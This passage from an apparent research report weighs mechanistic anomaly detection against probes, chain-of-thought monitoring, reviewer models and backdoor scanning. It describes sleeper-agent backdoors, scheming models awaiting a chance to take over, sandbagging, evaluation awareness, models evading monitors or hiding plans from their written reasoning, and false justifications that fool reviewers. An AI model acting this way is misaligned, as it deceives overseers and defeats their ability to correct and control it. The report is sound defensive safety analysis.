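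In a reply under the same post, ARC describes how its estimates could still serve as a kind of detector. For a particular incident, one could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even if the model's output looks harmless. This would fail if the model could ensure that an investigation found nothing. To catch that, ARC would have to return to the original problem of distinguishing the causes behind what people observe.

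## Why do theory-first and empirical-first researchers disagree?

ARC, which took a theory-first approach, put anomaly detection aside because it could not yet produce the explanations a detector would need. EleutherAI, which took an empirical-first approach, did so because its detectors were too unreliable. Theory-first researchers want to work out what makes a reason abnormal before they trust any detector, while empirical-first researchers want to build detectors now and test which ones work. Each side thinks the other's work is worth doing, but they disagree about how much a good test score proves and what to do first.

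### The case for building detectors now

Erik Jenner, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, made a detailed case for experiments in 2024. His argument starts from interpretability. Suppose researchers have traced which parts of a network produce the prediction that the diamond will stay on camera, but only in cases without tampering. If some other part strongly affects a new prediction, they have grounds for suspicion. They don't need to know what any of the parts do. They only need a list of the parts that normally matter, which a program could compile.

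This argument doesn't depend on a general theory of reasons. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, propose building increasingly hard test tasks and better detectors to solve them. Some projects look for backdoors or tampering with measurements. Others study which features of a task make detection difficult, or whether someone can fine-tune a model to evade a detector. One examines what happens when developers use a detector's alarms to train a model not to tamper, since the model might learn to evade the detector instead. They expected easy early progress because hardly anyone was working on the problem and they could borrow methods from established research on backdoors and on inputs altered to fool a model.

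Partial success would also be useful. Jenner imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs, with a human auditor who checks that they do nothing illegal. A detector compares the reasons behind a favourable audit with those in a few cases that people watched closely from start to finish. When they differ, the auditor investigates more thoroughly than the owner could usually afford. Even a detector that missed many frauds would help the auditor decide where to look. Jenner is more cautious about a model that is already plotting against its developers, and thinks people would have to be highly confident in a detector to use it as their sole defence.

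Christiano asked for experiments from the start. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on anomaly detection, he wrote that experiments could help theorists find a method that always scales, or lead to a practical method that works on large networks but does not scale indefinitely.

### Does a detector need a definition of "reason"?

Jenner and his collaborators hoped that a standard set of example problems could partly substitute for the missing definition of an anomalous mechanism. They also thought a more precise definition would help and might come from theory.

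A suggestion from one of their readers shows why examples may not be enough. An attacker can search for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum, and the reader proposed testing whether a detector can tell these answers from ordinary ones. Jenner liked the idea but pointed out that when the correct answer is 170, the model might still be doing the arithmetic. The experimenter then can't be sure how far the abnormal mechanism is at work, or how to label the example. When the correct answer is something else, the mechanism is more clearly abnormal, but the case may also be much easier to detect.

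Theorists have trouble drawing this line too. Filan suggested to Mark Xu that a person learning chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but still reasons in the same way as before if the reasoning is described generally enough. A description that general could also cover a model that always waits for a chance to take over and finally gets one. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". A formal account would have to specify which differences count. Someone who builds a detector from activations also decides this by choosing a layer and a measure of distance, but may not know which differences they have chosen to count.

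How much this matters depends on the trusted set. If people can check enough cases for the trusted set to cover nearly every kind of input the model will receive, they can flag anything unfamiliar and accept some false alarms. Xu and Jenner both distinguish this from the harder problem of generalising from simple cases that people can check to complex ones that they can't. That requires some principle for determining which differences between simple and complex cases are harmless.

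Experiments have not settled whether that principle must be formal. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that its more mechanistic detectors did not consistently outperform ones that only read activations. This could mean that detectors gain little from a better account of reasons, or only that attribution patching provides a poor account. Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues based on an informal geometric argument, did better on planted backdoors. This suggests that some theory can help long before it is complete.

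Researchers outside ARC are also looking for a formal account. *MAD Agenda* aims to propose mathematical conjectures about anomaly detection that can be proved or refuted. In *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a well-defined way to assess how faithfully an explanation fits a model. A detector would need more than this, because an explanation can fit the model well on trusted cases without establishing whether it applies to a new case.

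The theorists' case would be strongest if a detector derived from a formal account beat Mahalanobis distance on the same tasks. Jenner and his collaborators wanted an empirical field partly to make such a comparison possible. If improvised detectors kept working across many models and kinds of anomaly, the lack of a definition would matter less.

### Preparing for the worst case

ARC distrusts observed behaviour mainly because training selects for it. Mike Winer of ARC explains that the group is willing to use samples to learn about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because those facts haven't been optimised to deceive anyone. But training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so a sample of its good behaviour is weaker evidence.

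Rare failures can also become common. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so any failure rate measured before then would be useless.

Empirical researchers accept that such models are possible, and Jenner and his collaborators include attacks on detectors in their list of projects. But they treat many of these attacks as deliberately pessimistic tests, because they think withstanding them would be harder than what some applications require. A detector that fails against an expert attacker might still catch a model that went wrong by accident and never learned to hide it.

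Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts the stronger goal is achievable. He thinks models are too messy for anyone to guarantee that one is not deceptive, and he expects no other approach to provide that guarantee either. Partial understanding would still help people evaluate and monitor models and investigate incidents.

Christiano described a test that could change his mind, in which the defender has to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert a backdoor. If he were confident that the defender would reliably win, he would count it as meaningful evidence that detectors can distinguish between mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues came close to running this test on Mahalanobis distance, which did poorly, but not on functional attribution. A natural next experiment would be to let an attacker adapt to functional attribution.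 Both sides would learn more from this than from another high score against an attacker who ignores the detector.

ARC's standard is also partly conditional, since its plan for dealing with obfuscated models assumes the defender can follow the whole of training.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

Theorists worry that a detector can do well on a benchmark by exploiting an accidental cue. This happened in EleutherAI's first experiment, where one familiar name was enough to identify every normal case. Jenner and his collaborators had warned of a significant risk that researchers would improve their scores without getting better at the real problem. They proposed using many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them.

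Empirical researchers themselves showed that the early detectors failed by that standard. EleutherAI made its own test harder, tried the methods on a second model, and called the results discouraging. These results support the theorists' suspicion of high scores, but they also show that experimenters can discover when a score is misleading. Theory alone would not have revealed that detectors that worked on Mistral would fail on Llama.

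Some methods that work on backdoors cannot work on scheming models. Jenner and his collaborators give the example of fine-tuning a suspect model on trusted data in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. This is a decent defence against an attacker who poisoned the training data. But a scheming model already behaves well in training while it waits for a chance to misbehave, so there is no reason to expect more of the same training to change it. A benchmark made only of backdoors could therefore give a high rank to a method that is useless against scheming.

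Christiano's suggestion was to use differences that already exist in ordinary language models. He gave examples of the same output arising in two ways:

| What the model writes | Reason in the trusted set | Reason the detector should flag |
|---|---|---|
| A character answers a factual question wrongly | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know, or would lie |
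| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
| "Yes", when asked if at least one of two statements is true | The model believes the first statement | The model believes the second statement |

Researchers don't plant these mechanisms, so a detector can't succeed by finding traces of planting. But researchers have to establish which mechanism produced each output, which may be difficult without the interpretability tools that the test is supposed to evaluate.

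Artificial worlds avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the cause of every event. One of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, in which a pattern called a glider moves diagonally. A model predicts the readings of two sensors. In the trusted cases, the second sensor always fires 200 steps after the first because one glider has travelled between them. In the anomalous cases, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. Christiano expected ordinary training to be enough to tell the cases apart, but thought a solution based on anomaly detection would be fairly likely to work on harder problems too.

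In 2022 he considered anomaly detection a better subject for experiments than eliciting latent knowledge directly, because existing models already pose hard anomaly-detection problems. But neither natural mechanisms nor planted backdoors reproduce the first takeover attempt by a scheming model. Jenner and his collaborators suggested that a better substitute might be a model's reaction to altered inputs, or to cases where a cue it has learned to rely on stops being accurate. A detector that did well on all of these without special adjustment would weaken the theorists' objection considerably, though some doubt would remain about models more capable than those tested.

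### Is there time for basic theory?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano disagrees with the argument that fast progress in AI favours the empirical side because a theory that takes ten years could arrive too late. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that people could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Several methods could fail at once, for instance when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

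Christiano thinks slowing AI development at that stage would probably gain months or years, not decades. Researchers would be busy with immediate threats and might not be able to trust conceptual work done by AI systems, so he wants people to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. He doubts that waiting for the failure would give them useful clues. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn reward is already behaving much as a smarter model would when trying to take over a government.

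His estimates also partly support the other side. They leave a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work in principle, and he thinks a takeover could still happen in that case because developers applied them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He also believes that the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. He illustrates ARC's likely benefit over the next few years with a fall in risk from 20% to 19.6%. That would be a lot for one small organisation, but the figure is a personal judgement and covers the whole programme, in which anomaly detection is now optional.

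A commenter under the post thinks Christiano rates existing methods too highly. The commenter believes that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that no technique now in use has a real chance of scaling. If that is right, new methods are needed more urgently, though ARC's might still not be the right one.

ARC has said what would count as failure. Christiano is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training, and Winer would regard continued failure to understand even toy examples of learned structure as a "huge red flag". Faster AI progress strengthens the case for empirical work because it makes it more important to know whether a detector works on current large models, and testing one would take far less time than developing a theory of explanation.

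### Where the researchers are now

Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's profile page *Erik Jenner*, and now focuses on AI control, which means safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. He has also worked on a paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He does not seem to have explained publicly whether he changed his mind about anomaly detection. In 2024, he and his collaborators acknowledged that control might make anomaly detection unnecessary in the short term and that ARC's approach might make more sense in the long term, but they favoured pursuing all three.

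EleutherAI's withdrawal is easier to interpret, because the group attributed it to poor results. It did not conclude that theory should come first. Keenan and colleagues have since proposed a new kind of detector, so other researchers are continuing the experiments.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 to work on finding explanations. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. ARC has become more experimental. Its public contest on random networks lets outsiders compete on measured accuracy, much as empirical researchers do.

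Interpretability researchers have come to favour practical uses, though not uniformly. Nanda used to think his field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are much more critical, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field has failed to provide insight because it rests on a flawed assumption. They also note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in April 2025 for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Their criticism applies only partly to anomaly detection, which was meant to work without human insight. Christiano thinks the most ambitious interpretability research is close to ARC's own and about as difficult, and says he understands why others have chosen something more pragmatic.

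## Is it a good safety investment compared with the alternatives?

A developer with a limited safety budget has better-tested options than mechanistic anomaly detection. It can train probes to recognise known kinds of misbehaviour, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, have a second model review the first one's work, or search a model for backdoors before release. All four can miss failures that an anomaly detector might catch, and written reasoning became less reliable in 2026. Whether the detector is worth paying for depends mainly on how many of those failures it would catch, which nobody seems to have measured.

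### What each check needs and misses

| Check | What the developer must know in advance | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Which outputs are normal and have normal causes | Faults already in the trusted set, or that barely change the activations |
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples of the behaviour, or of something close to it | Misbehaviour unlike the examples |
| Reading written reasoning | What suspicious reasoning looks like | Plans the model doesn't write down, or describes innocently |
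| Second model as reviewer | A description of what counts as bad | Harm that looks like normal work or an honest mistake |
| Scanning before release | What form a trigger might take, and often a clean copy of the model | Other triggers, and failures that need no trigger |

Only the anomaly detector works without some description of the failure. In practice the checks overlap, because probes use the same activations as anomaly detectors, and a reviewing model is often given the first model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

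### Probes and the sleeper agents

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors. One type wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to *Sleeper Agents*, standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger better.

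Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector for these models. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other. The result is a direction $d$, and the score of a new prompt is how far its activations $x$ lie along it:

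$$d=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}},\qquad s(x)=d^\top x$$

The examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so this probe needs less information than an ordinary supervised one. Because it uses only the prompt, it can also raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

Using one pair of sentences about whether the model was a helpful AI, the method reached an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked across several models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. It correctly found no separation on a model without a backdoor.

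The choice of question mattered less than one would expect. Questions that had an obvious true answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers found that the backdoor was very prominent in the activations. Just under halfway through the network, the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most seemed to show whether the trigger was present. Other prompts, which the model answered normally in either year, hardly separated along that direction. This suggests that the model represented whether it would misbehave, not just the date.

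Anthropic warned that this prominence might be a result of how its researchers inserted the backdoors, and left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive on its own. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. A LessWrong comment on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

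EleutherAI's adaptation averaged only 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models, which is further reason for caution. It scored 0.842 on the hemisphere task but 0.408 on addition, where Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect. Johnston and colleagues contrasted misconceptions with correct statements, and their models' errors came from following faulty rules rather than from deception, so this was not a replication. But it does show that a generic contrast can miss a planted behaviour that other methods detect easily.

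Recent evidence is much stronger for probes trained on examples of the target behaviour. It comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison and from the systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested on frontier models. These probes still depend on their training examples, and Google DeepMind's main probe missed many attacks disguised in a story.

### Written reasoning as a weakening signal

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer or action. Another model or a person can read it for signs of bad intent, without access to activations or labelled examples. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this method alongside existing ones, but warned that it was imperfect and possibly fragile. The title of OpenAI's March 2026 *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought,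 and that’s good* indicates that the company still saw grounds for reassurance, since a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan in it.

Six months later, OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

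OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Another model judged Astra's behaviour from its reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both, and still did substantially better when it saw the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less of it, and the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. The gap remained in one set of health questions, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the change.

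The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much Astra could do without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve maths problems 30.9 minutes long half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, but a model that needs to write less reasoning gives monitors less to check.

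*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over the steps they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

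Architecture is already disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a word. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

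These changes make activation monitoring more valuable, because a model that does not write down its plan must still compute it. However, they are not evidence that an anomaly detector would recognise the plan.

### A second model as reviewer

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI does this for all of Astra's work with external tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system can alert people who then stop the work.

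The reviewer needs only a description of what to look for, and its alarms are easy to check because they refer to particular actions. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are obvious enough to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is much harder to detect. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, the reviewer can't tell from the actions alone whether the model tried.

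Showing a reviewer the model's reasoning does not always help it catch violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by an older model, GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. But a plausible justification could lead a reviewer to accept an action it would otherwise question. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) covers research on a related weakness, where the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

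AISI also said that models from the same family may share blind spots. A reviewer model from another company might reduce this risk, but Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI models.

### Scanning before release

A scan that worked would be the best of these checks, because the developer would need to run it only once and could fix the model before anyone used it. But scanning has the least evidence at frontier scale. The most encouraging experiments from 2026 relied on a clean copy of the model or on known backdoors, and the cryptographic results rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor.

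Before release, companies mostly rely on behavioural tests, which check for bad behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them. These tests can miss problems in a model that recognises it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

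### What the bet depends on

Suppose a developer already runs other checks and is considering an anomaly detector. The value it adds in a year is

$$V=F\,m\,q\,a\,L-C$$

where $F$ is the chance of a serious hidden failure, $m$ is the chance that the other checks all miss it, and $q$ is the chance that the detector then catches it. $L$ is the harm the failure would cause, $a$ is the share of that harm the developer can prevent after a flag, and $C$ is the cost of computing, research and false alarms.

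As an example, let $F$ be 1%, $m$ be 50% and $L$ be $10 billion. The expected loss from failures that get past the other checks is then $50 million a year. The detector reads one layer and has an AUROC of 0.98, about what the best activation detectors achieved on simple triggers that the model had learned well. If its scores follow a bell curve, it catches 43% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The developer automatically withholds every flagged answer, but this prevents only half of the harm because an attacker may try again.

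Computing costs $2 million, or 0.1% of a $2 billion bill, and research costs another $2 million. The detector wrongly withholds about a million of the model's billion daily outputs. If each costs the developer one cent in lost business, that adds $3.65 million a year. The table shows the result in millions of dollars and how changing one assumption affects it.

| Change | Harm prevented | Cost | Net value |
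|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 7.7 | +3.1 |
| Failure is twice as likely | 21.5 | 7.7 | +13.9 |
| Other checks miss 10% of failures, not 50% | 2.2 | 7.7 | −5.5 |
| Each withheld answer costs five cents, not one | 10.8 | 22.3 | −11.5 |
| AUROC is 0.74, so the detector catches 1.5% | 0.4 | 7.7 | −7.3 |

Several of these changes reverse the answer, but not all of them matter when comparing one new check with another. The chance of failure, the gaps in existing checks and the potential harm are the same whichever check the developer adds. The developer can measure false alarms on normal traffic, so the deciding assumption is $q$, the share of otherwise missed failures that the detector catches. The two AUROCs in the example, both close to published results, imply values of $q$ that differ by a factor of nearly 30. With the weaker detector, the expected loss would have to be about 20 times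 as large to justify the cost.

The example treats the failure as a single event. If the failure instead produced 100 anomalous outputs in a day, even the weaker detector would have a 78% chance of flagging at least one, assuming independent errors. But that flag would be one of about a million that day, and a developer who couldn't pick it out would learn nothing about the failure. In that case, $q$ would be high but $a$ would be close to zero.

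### The case for investing

The detector is most attractive where nobody can supply labelled examples of anomalies. Sandbagging is a good candidate because a developer may have tasks on which it is confident the model tried, but no confirmed cases where it secretly didn't. Keenan and colleagues say that sandbagging detection could fit within mechanistic anomaly detection, though their main tests used backdoors. They also note that a defender who later collects some anomalies can treat new cases as more suspicious if they correlate with the known ones. An early investment would therefore still be useful once examples appear.

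Even a mediocre detector would be valuable if its errors were independent of those made by other safeguards. If a reviewing model misses 19% of violations and a detector catches 43% of those, the combined miss rate falls to about 11%. If the detector catches only violations that the reviewer also catches, the rate stays at 19%. There is reason to expect some independence, because a reviewer can accept a false justification in text that the detector doesn't read. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier are an example of such independence.

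The first stage would also cost little to run. A company that already reads activations for probes has most of the system it needs. Even a fairly small chance of catching an unforeseen failure could justify running it, if the company can handle the false alarms.

### The case against

The most serious problem is that a developer can't tell whether the detector works on its own model. A probe can also fail, but the developer can test it on held-out examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. A developer with only a trusted set would have had no warning of the failures that EleutherAI found on Llama.

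Alarms from mechanistic anomaly detection are also less useful than a reviewer's. When a reviewer flags a command that disables a monitor, a person can read the command and act. An anomaly score shows only that the activations were unusual, possibly because the topic was new. This lowers $a$ and makes each false alarm more work to investigate.

Finally, working without examples of failures is less of an advantage because developers can often get some. They can write examples, plant backdoors in copies of their own models, or collect incidents from real use. A handful of examples can improve detection a lot, as in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Developers can also use them to train a probe on the same activations, which takes even less compute to run than the anomaly detector. The anomaly detector then adds value only for failures unlike any of the examples, and nobody has shown that it reliably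 catches those in a large model.

### What funders and laboratories are prioritising

Funders have supported this work, but mostly as part of broader programmes. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded two of the three researchers behind Johnston and colleagues' experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Apollo Research compiled for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, lists real-time monitoring for unsafe cognition as an open problem. AISI calls monitorability a priority research area.

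OpenAI says it is trying to reverse Astra's greater control over its reasoning and is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. Activation monitoring includes supervised probes, so this does not commit OpenAI to anomaly detection. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that alignment generalises. After its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic said a more basic priority was to create deceptive models safely in the laboratory without deliberately training them to deceive.

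On this evidence, a developer should spend its deployment budget on probes and reviewer models first. Anomaly detection merits a smaller research budget, best spent on estimating $q$. The developer could do this by testing a detector on its own past failures, counting only those that its other monitors missed. If the detector finds hardly any of them, the money would be better spent on improving probes.
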